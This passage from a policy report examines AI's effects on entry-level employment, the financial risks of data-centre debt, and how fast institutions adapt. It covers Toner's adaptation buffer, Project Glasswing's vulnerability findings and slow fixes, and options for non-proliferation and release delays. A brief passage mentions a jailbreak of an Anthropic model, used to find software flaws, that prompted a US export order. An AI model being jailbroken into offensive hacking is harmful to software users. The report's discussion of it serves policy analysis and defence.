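The strongest sign of an effect on employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and split them into five groups.

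Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

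By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it had widened by four points in eleven months. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The first version of the study, from August 2025, became known for a figure of 13%, which was calculated with a different method.

The shortfall comes from weaker hiring. Young people in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before, whereas mass dismissals would have pushed that rate up. A hiring slump can leave the unemployment rate unchanged if fewer people lose or leave their jobs. For example, if the monthly job-loss rate fell from 0.92% to 0.8% and the job-finding rate fell from 23% to 20%, unemployment would still be 3.8%. But people without jobs would have to search for longer, which is especially hard on new graduates because they have no job to keep.

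Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations using Anthropic's data on which tasks people hand over to Claude entirely and which they do together with it. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mostly work with Claude. This pattern fits an effect of AI better than a general downturn. One possible reason young workers are affected is that graduates have mainly textbook knowledge, which AI replaces more easily than judgement from experience.

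### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The timing makes AI's effect on hiring hard to isolate. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage companies from hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

Interest rates don't seem to explain the gap. On average, the occupations most exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates than others, because construction and similar work is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth, or 17.8 points less after adjusting for interest rates. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mainly through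 industries that make goods. But the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. The rest left relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations changes the result little, so the decline isn't confined to programmers.

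Education is a more serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only weakly significant. The data can't distinguish between two explanations. Something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

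Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and reduced hiring of beginners. Remote work may make companies less willing to hire beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained.

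The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of young people grew only 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points less in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did well nationally. Some young people whom ADP's clients no longer hire may be finding similar work elsewhere.

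Suppose that the United States has about nine million full-time workers aged 22 to 25, and that 57% of them were in exposed jobs in 2022, as in the payroll data. If the 21-point divergence applied to the whole country and AI had caused all of it, a rough calculation gives a little over one million missing jobs for young people, about half of the two million needed for a shock. The national survey suggests that the true number is much smaller, and AI may have caused only part of it.

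### Studies that find little effect

The best evidence against an AI effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in pay and hours between workers who took up chatbots and similar workers who didn't. This method cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates.

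*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations studied, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, and little of that gain translated into higher pay. A later version of the paper ruled out effects larger than 2% two years on, including for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

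In the latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (March 2026), Humlum and Vestergaard put more stress on what has changed. They report that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that new AI-related tasks were common, but earnings and hours still had not changed. Companies seem to reorganise work long before they change how many people they employ. If so, surveys of workers' tasks would reveal a coming shock earlier than employment figures would.

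The Danish and American results can both be right. The Danish surveys were done when people mainly asked chatbots questions, while the American payroll data run to June 2026, when agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. The Danish method is better for identifying what AI caused, because it compares people who use AI with people who don't. But it could miss an effect that reaches both groups, such as companies everywhere hiring fewer graduates because they expect AI to improve.

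Other American research finds little disruption overall. In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab measured how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT came out. The mix was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. A study like this would detect a large shift between occupations but could easily miss a fall in hiring of one small age group.

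Anthropic's leaders have publicly given different assessments of AI's effect on jobs. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued from the data so far that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is compatible with Amodei's warning, which was about the future. McCrory also co-authored the model in which unemployment could reach 11.9% by 2030.

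One official figure that looks worrying is the American labour share, which fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Brown. It can't be compared directly with the 56% in the substantial scenario, because the model starts from a conventional estimate of 60% and the official series evidently measures something narrower. The labour share had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT. Still, it is worth watching for harm that job counts would miss.

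By the working thresholds, no economic shock from AI had begun by mid-2026. Young people looking for a first office job may already be worse off, though the evidence doesn't show how much of this is due to AI.

### A shock that starts in financial markets

Investors' expectations about AI can cause job losses before any employer has replaced a worker with it. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect over many years. Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year. If investors expect this to continue forever and want a return of 8% a year, the company is worth $1.25 billion. If they come to believe that AI will wipe out its profits after five years, it is worth about $400 million, although this year's profit hasn't changed. If the company owes $500 million, it is then worth less than its debts. Lenders may refuse to renew its loans, and it may have to lay off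 staff immediately.

Investors have already reacted in this way to single companies. In May 2023 the shares of Chegg, which sells homework help, lost almost half their value in a day after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was reducing its number of new customers. One such fall does not endanger the economy, and another company may gain what Chegg lost. The economy would be in danger if investors marked down whole industries at once and the same banks and funds had lent to all of them. Investors could also be wrong, and people would then lose their jobs because of a forecast that never came true.

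The other financial danger is that AI earns too little. The largest cloud companies have sold large amounts of bonds to build data centres, and the Bank of England has warned that the growing use of debt to pay for AI could threaten financial stability. Financing can also be circular, for example when a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

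Debt makes the timing of adoption crucial. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion of it at 7% interest, with the loan to be repaid in equal parts over five years. In the first year it owes $1.6 billion in repayments and $560 million in interest, or about $2.2 billion. It can pay this if it earns the $3 billion it planned after running costs, but not if customers adopt AI half as fast as expected and it earns $1.5 billion. Customers who arrive three years late are little help, because by then the lenders may have taken over and the chips will be out of date.

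Something similar happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but it grew too slowly for them to repay their debts, and several went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002. The 2008 crisis was much worse than the mild recession of 2001, largely because banks had borrowed heavily to hold the assets that lost value. If data centres failed financially, the damage would therefore depend on who had lent the money and how much those lenders had themselves borrowed.

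This shock would come mainly from adoption that is too slow. But data centres could also disappoint investors while adoption is fast, if competition from cheap open-weight models pushed prices so low that businesses used a great deal of AI but paid very little for it. Office workers could then lose jobs to AI in the same year that its suppliers went bankrupt.

For a few months, the unemployment rate alone might not be enough to distinguish a data-centre bust from a shock caused by automation. A bust would first put builders, electricians and equipment makers' staff out of work. Automation would hit office workers first, and in Anthropic's scenarios it leaves electricians better off than before.

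## Can institutions adapt in the time available?

Institutions adapt at very different speeds. A browser maker can send out a fix within a week, while governments have given themselves until 2035 to replace the encryption that quantum computers could break. Whether the time needed to adapt (R) exceeds the time before a capability is widespread (L) depends on the institution and on when it starts, because it can begin preparing before the capability exists.

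### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner proposed a strategy based on early preparation in April 2025. Her adaptation buffer opens when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous ability, and it closes when that ability becomes widely available. In symbols, its length is:

B = F + L

Here F is the warning time before the ability first appears in a frontier model, and L is the lag before it spreads. If nobody foresees the ability, F is zero and institutions have only L in which to adapt. For hacking, AISI estimates that L is four to seven months.

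Toner describes two ways to give institutions a longer buffer in which to adapt. Better forecasts, for example from uplift trials, let them start preparing earlier. A limited delay before others can match or publish a dangerous capability gives them more time before it spreads.

Toner suggests using the buffer to prepare for hacking by helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as examples, since she isn't a security specialist. She thinks having a better model than the attackers will protect defenders only in some cases, and treats it as one part of the strategy. Some people argue that defenders can always use a better model and will therefore be safe without other measures.

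Toner also warns that the strategy may fail. New techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this when it more than doubled its model's score for building exploits in two months without training a new base model. Infrastructure companies may also find it too hard to change their practices in time. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil all arrive within a few years.

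### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework for choosing what to do during the buffer. It assumes a capability will spread and sorts the ways to reduce the harm into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers are a form of avoidance. For defence, companies can use AI to find and repair flaws, and can share information about attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims and drills for restarting the grid.

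Planners can prepare remedies without knowing which flaw attackers will use. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. The same method would work after an attack planned by AI, if the power company still employs people who know how to operate the switches manually.

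Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures the result. They expect trouble especially at the last stage, because the relevant people may not know about the danger, their institutions may lack staff and money, or countries may fail to coordinate.

### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a test of the adaptation buffer. Through it, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. The project began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more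 organisations joined on 2 June. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, also titled *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the expansion reached more than 15 countries and focused on sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

The first partners had 143 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and the organisations that joined in June had at most 87.

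Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners had repaired by 28 August, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own software without announcing each repair. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic had released too little detail to explain why.

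Outsiders can inspect only Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Anthropic lists some of the findings in a public ledger and publishes totals on a dashboard. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has checked the ledger several times. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in his November review he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

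VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the same data and found a less dismal record. The ledger's figure of 217 leaves out many repairs, whereas the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The September figures in the table come from an earlier review, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

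| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported, with no fix marked in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 | +2,770 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Fixed according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

VulnCheck emphasised that there were only 15 new fixes in two months, but the dashboard shows about 14 times as many. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and KIberblick notes that the company's review ends with an advertisement for its own products. Even the dashboard shows slow progress, though. Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 12% of them. At the autumn's pace of about 26 fixes a week, fixing the rest would take more than three years. The true backlog is smaller, because some of the reports are wrong.

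### Why finding outran fixing

Anthropic says a model can find flaws much faster than people can check them. For each possible flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years to review, and the model was finding thousands more every month.

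Once a flaw is reported, someone has to write a fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

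The May update gave three reasons for the low number. It was early in the 90 days that Anthropic allows for repairs, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were already overloaded. The first reason had weakened by mid-November, because some of the serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline by then.

Many reports also describe something minor or harmless. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's count, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still awaiting assessment. Anthropic had meanwhile sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything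 at once, which relieved its own bottleneck by moving the checking to them.

Better reports might speed up repairs. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search for flaws and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. It credits checking each finding and including proof. KIberblick sent an average of eight reports to each project and Anthropic sent between seven and eight, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference in repair rates. But KIberblick is reporting on its own work, and its 15 projects may be easier to work with than Anthropic's 680.

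Flaws are fixed much faster when the people who find them also control the software. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Project Glasswing's head start therefore probably helped large software companies most. A longer head start would have helped open-source projects much less unless they also had more people to check reports and write fixes.

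Anthropic's disclosure rules were also too slow for a buffer this short. Maintainers had 90 days to fix a flaw, so those who received a report after 30 May could still have been within the deadline when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The old rules assumed that people would write every fix and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but Anthropic says neither is still true.

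A shorter deadline for fixing a flaw makes sense if attackers will find it anyway, but the volunteers who maintain the software still have limited time. Anthropic says it will suggest a patch where possible and agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. It also allows more time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

### Devices that cannot update quickly

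GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks in 12 to 48 hours, so even weekly updates can arrive days too late. Medical and industrial equipment often goes much longer without a fix.

Guidance published by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2016 gives medical device makers up to 60 days to distribute a fix for an unacceptable risk, and hospitals must then find time to install it. Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Industrial plants can take longer. American nuclear reactors shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and work that requires a shutdown may have to wait for the next refuelling. Keeping the equipment off the internet can give operators some of the time they need.

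### Replacing the world's encryption

Encryption shows how slow adaptation can be even with decades of warning. Much of today's internet traffic is protected by encryption that relies on mathematical problems ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. NIST asked for replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. The US and British governments aim to complete the switch by 2035.

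The hard part is finding every place that uses the old methods. Encryption is built into bank cards, factory equipment and programs whose suppliers have gone out of business. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method. Software that updates itself is again far ahead in switching. According to Cloudflare, more than half of the human web traffic it received by late 2025 used encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

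Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for this. If S is the number of years for which a message must stay secret, the message is in danger when:

S + R > L

Suppose a hospital sends patient records that must stay secret for 30 years, and it will finish replacing its encryption at the end of 2035, nine years from now. The last records it sends under the old encryption will stay secret long enough only if nobody can break that encryption for the next 39 years.

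AI has made L harder to estimate. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main replacements. One gives a quantum attack that solves certain lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises everyone to continue switching to the replacements. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

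The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, which are more worrying for the timetable. They led US officials to urge a faster change, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If a weakness can be exploited without a quantum computer, L depends on how soon someone else discovers it. Another AI model might find it within months, as already happens with software flaws.

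### Laws, benefits and retraining

Ordinary legislation is slower than the spread of hacking models. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Governments can move much faster in an emergency. The US Congress passed the CARES Act, its main COVID-19 relief law, in March 2020, about a week after its introduction in the Senate.

That law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took about four to seven weeks on average to make the first payments, depending on the programme. Congress had chosen a flat sum partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a share of each person's former wage. As a result, most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Bernardi and colleagues mention that compensation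 for income lost to AI could, in principle, also exceed the loss.

Regular unemployment benefits are less suited to a slow search for a new occupation. In most American states they last up to 26 weeks, about two months less than the median respondent in Korinek and colleagues' survey expected the search to take. New graduates, the group with the clearest signs of harm so far, usually get nothing if they can't find a first job, because benefits require a record of recent work.

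Retraining takes longer to help. *What Works?* (2018), by the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. It found that training had little effect on employment in the first year after it ended, with larger gains after two or three years. AI also makes it harder to choose what to teach, because a bookkeeping course may be out of date before the student graduates. Money to help people through the first year of a shock therefore has to come from benefits rather than from the new jobs that training might lead to.

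### How the response times compare

The table measures time from a different starting point in each row because institutions face different deadlines. For software, time starts when a fix becomes public, and for vaccines, when a disease is first reported. For benefits and retraining, it starts when job losses speed up. They have to arrive before most of the rise in unemployment has happened, which takes about a year.

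| Response | Time needed (R) | Time available (L) | Is R longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a browser | Up to a week with weekly releases | 12 to 48 hours (Ament and colleagues) | Yes, by days |
| Repairing hospital devices | Up to 60 days for the manufacturer (Food and Drug Administration), plus installation | 12 to 48 hours if attackers can reach the device | Yes, by months |
| Repairs that require a reactor shutdown | Up to 18 to 24 months (Energy Information Administration) | The same, but attackers usually need another way in | Yes, unless isolation works |
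| Replacing encryption | 11 years from the first standards to the 2035 target | Unknown | Possibly |
| Producing a vaccine | 11 months for COVID-19 | About ten weeks until the World Health Organization declared a pandemic | Yes, by months |
| Passing an ordinary law | More than three years for the AI Act | Four to seven months for hacking ability (AISI) | Yes, by years |
| Passing an emergency law and paying extra benefits | Five to eight weeks in 2020 | About a year | No |
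| Retraining workers | Two to three years after the course (Card and colleagues) | About a year | Yes, by a year or more |

R exceeds L in most rows, so few institutions can wait until a capability has spread. But several of these times include work that people can do in advance. Congress could pass a benefits law now that takes effect only if unemployment rises, and a hospital can separate its scanners from the internet before anyone finds a flaw in them. R also exceeds L for browsers, but this has led to a few days of danger rather than a disaster. The damage that can happen during the gap matters more than the gap itself, and it is potentially far greater for vaccines and hospitals.

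### Who gets left out

Early access mostly reaches organisations that already have security teams. Project Glasswing had about 200 members across all sectors after its expansion, while the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. A small water company doesn't write its own software, so a model that finds flaws is less useful to it than a technician who can install updates and practise running the pumps by hand.

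Access has widened since then. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access. Maintainers of important open-source projects can have their code scanned for free, and some qualify for six months of Claude Ultra. These offers save maintainers money, but the scans also give them more reports to check. Since 26 October, curl has told people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly because Stenberg's team could no longer handle the "avalanche" in private.

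Whole countries can also be left out. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the countries most at risk are the 193 without a frontier developer to tax or regulate. The first Glasswing participants included no company or government outside the United States, and the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to add more participants. Early access to the defence depended on decisions by one company and one government, even though criminals with AI can attack people in any country.

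About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office services. If foreign customers replace them with AI, the Philippines loses their wages, and most of the AI companies' profits are taxable elsewhere. Workers there who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits for at most two months. The International Labour Organization estimates that only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receives any benefit.

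Leicht also warns countries against building inferior national AI systems and protecting them from foreign competition, since local companies would then fall behind too. This advice rests on the view that in contests such as hacking and financial trading, a good model loses to a better one. Leicht doubted that open-weight developers could keep up, but in November Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the hacking ability of a closed model released only five months earlier. So far, countries without a frontier developer can get good models. They have more trouble paying for the people, computers and social insurance needed to adapt.

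Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is more hopeful about countries that don't lead in AI. Jackson, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that a country's success with AI depends on the benefit left after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. If AI adds $100 billion a year to one country's economy but causes $60 billion of damage, a more cautious country that gains $70 billion and suffers $10 billion of damage comes out $20 billion ahead. This argument works best for rich countries that choose to adopt AI slowly. A poor country may adopt it slowly and still be unable to afford good protection against attacks from abroad.

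### Two crises at once

A security crisis and an economic one would compete for officials' attention more than for money. If ten million Americans lost their jobs and each received $450 a week for 26 weeks, the benefits would cost $117 billion, almost 40 times the roughly $3 billion yearly budget of CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency. A government that can pay for those benefits can also afford to keep funding CISA. But trained staff are hard to replace quickly, and CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. The same legislators and the state employees who keep the benefit systems running would also have to deal with both crises.

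Security crises and economic disruption can make each other worse. In June 2022 a cyberattack on Geographic Solutions, a company that runs benefit websites for American states, disrupted payments in Tennessee, where about 12,000 people relied on them. Emergency spending also attracts criminals. The US Government Accountability Office estimates that fraud in unemployment benefits cost between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic. States had relaxed some checks to get money out quickly, and thieves used stolen identities to claim it. Criminals targeting a similar programme today would have much better tools.

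Bernardi and colleagues warn that if governments respond late to mass job losses, the resulting anger and instability could be harder to deal with than the job losses were at first. An unstable government would also find it harder to organise tighter security across public and private systems, which Lawfare calls a "heavy lift".

Some spending helps with both security and economic disruption. A modern benefits system, for example, can pay each person the right amount and is harder to break into. Jackson likewise recommends building resilience at every level, from individuals and companies to local and national government.

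Automatic rules save officials' time during a crisis. American law already extends unemployment benefits by 13 weeks in states where unemployment is high and rising. But the choice of trigger matters, because AI could make it much harder for young people to find a first job while barely changing the unemployment rate, and the extension would then never start.

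## Would slowing or restricting the spread help?

Most institutions need more time to adapt to a new capability than they currently get. Governments and AI companies could try to give them more time by permanently keeping dangerous capabilities from most people, delaying their spread for some months, or slowing the development of new ones. They could instead let models spread and focus on strengthening defences. The table compares these strategies by their effects on L (the time before a capability is widespread), R (the time institutions need to adapt) and the distribution of power.

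| Strategy | L | R | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting non-proliferation | Longer at first, but harder to maintain every year | No direct effect | Governments that license chips and models |
| Delay | Months longer, unless somebody else publishes the capability | Shorter for organisations that get early access | Whoever chooses the early users |
| Pacing the frontier | The same or shorter, although new capabilities appear later | No direct effect, but more time to plan | Leading developers, unless the rules prevent it |
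| Openness with hardening | Close to zero for whatever developers publish | Shorter, if somebody pays for the defences | Smaller companies, researchers and countries without a frontier developer |

### Lasting non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a three-part plan to keep powerful AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would treat powerful AI as they treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

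Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and the chips could also report their own location. Information security means protecting a model's weights from thieves, including dishonest employees. Safeguards would detect and block harmful requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

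Chips are the most promising thing to control because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They conclude that people without many chips can't get very capable AI.

Toner objects that this confuses two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best models are at a given time, and training them takes enormous data centres that governments can find. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and it gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Preventing misuse requires controlling fixed capabilities. Toner compares this to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium each year, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough to build one and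 inspectors had to watch anyone who owned such a plot.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips for three months today. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the same job will take about 46 chips after three years and one or two after five. If efficiency only triples each year, it will still take only about 41 chips after five years. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is consistent with this, because it shows that more computing power produces better models, not that a given ability will always need the same amount.

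Restrictions are even harder to enforce once a model's weights are published. GLM-5.3 fits on about three powerful chips, so inspectors would have to track individual servers to keep criminals from running it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons:

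- AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon.
- AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own.
- A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

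The last reason is weaker for misuse than for competition between countries, because a model that can guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen may be dangerous even if better models exist. But the argument about ingredients applies to every capability.

Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that they don't need to stop everyone. Terrorists are unlikely to train their own models soon, and China has as much reason as the United States to fear a pandemic. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If both governments stopped their developers from publishing models with one specific skill, such as designing pathogens, L for that skill might grow from months to years. This would be most useful in biology, where defences take longest to build. The delay would still end eventually,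 because training costs would continue to fall.

A successful policy would lengthen the lag for the restricted capability, but AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking has shrunk. This is evidence about how hard the task is, but it doesn't test the full programme, which no government has tried.

### Delay

Toner supports a limited delay because it lengthens the adaptation buffer. Horowitz and Kahn likewise think that export controls can provide time, and that what matters is how a country uses it.

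A company can delay the spread of its own model by releasing it in stages, starting with trusted defenders. It can also check who its customers are. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to their models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners.

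The order of 12 June was compulsory, and it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This was apparently the first use of national security powers to restrict exports of AI models rather than chips or other hardware, according to The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models*. Anthropic withdrew both models because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

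Anthropic said the government offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak that prompted the order. The company examined what it believed was the underlying report and said the software flaws found with the jailbreak were minor, already known, and possible to find with other public models, such as GPT-5.5.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

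Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, a small part of the usual lag, and defenders lost access along with any attackers. The order had a larger effect on the distribution of power. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Senate negotiators were working on a bill along these lines in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Such a law would have clearer limits than an unpublished order, though it would also make the power permanent.

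One objection to any delay is that institutions may waste it. Project Glasswing's head start mainly helped companies that could repair their own software, and did much less for volunteer maintainers. The best measure of a delay is therefore how many serious flaws users have patched by the day the weights become available, rather than its length in months.

### Can one country delay what another publishes?

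A capability becomes free to download when the fastest publisher releases it. If only American and Chinese developers are close to the frontier:

L = min(L_US, L_China)

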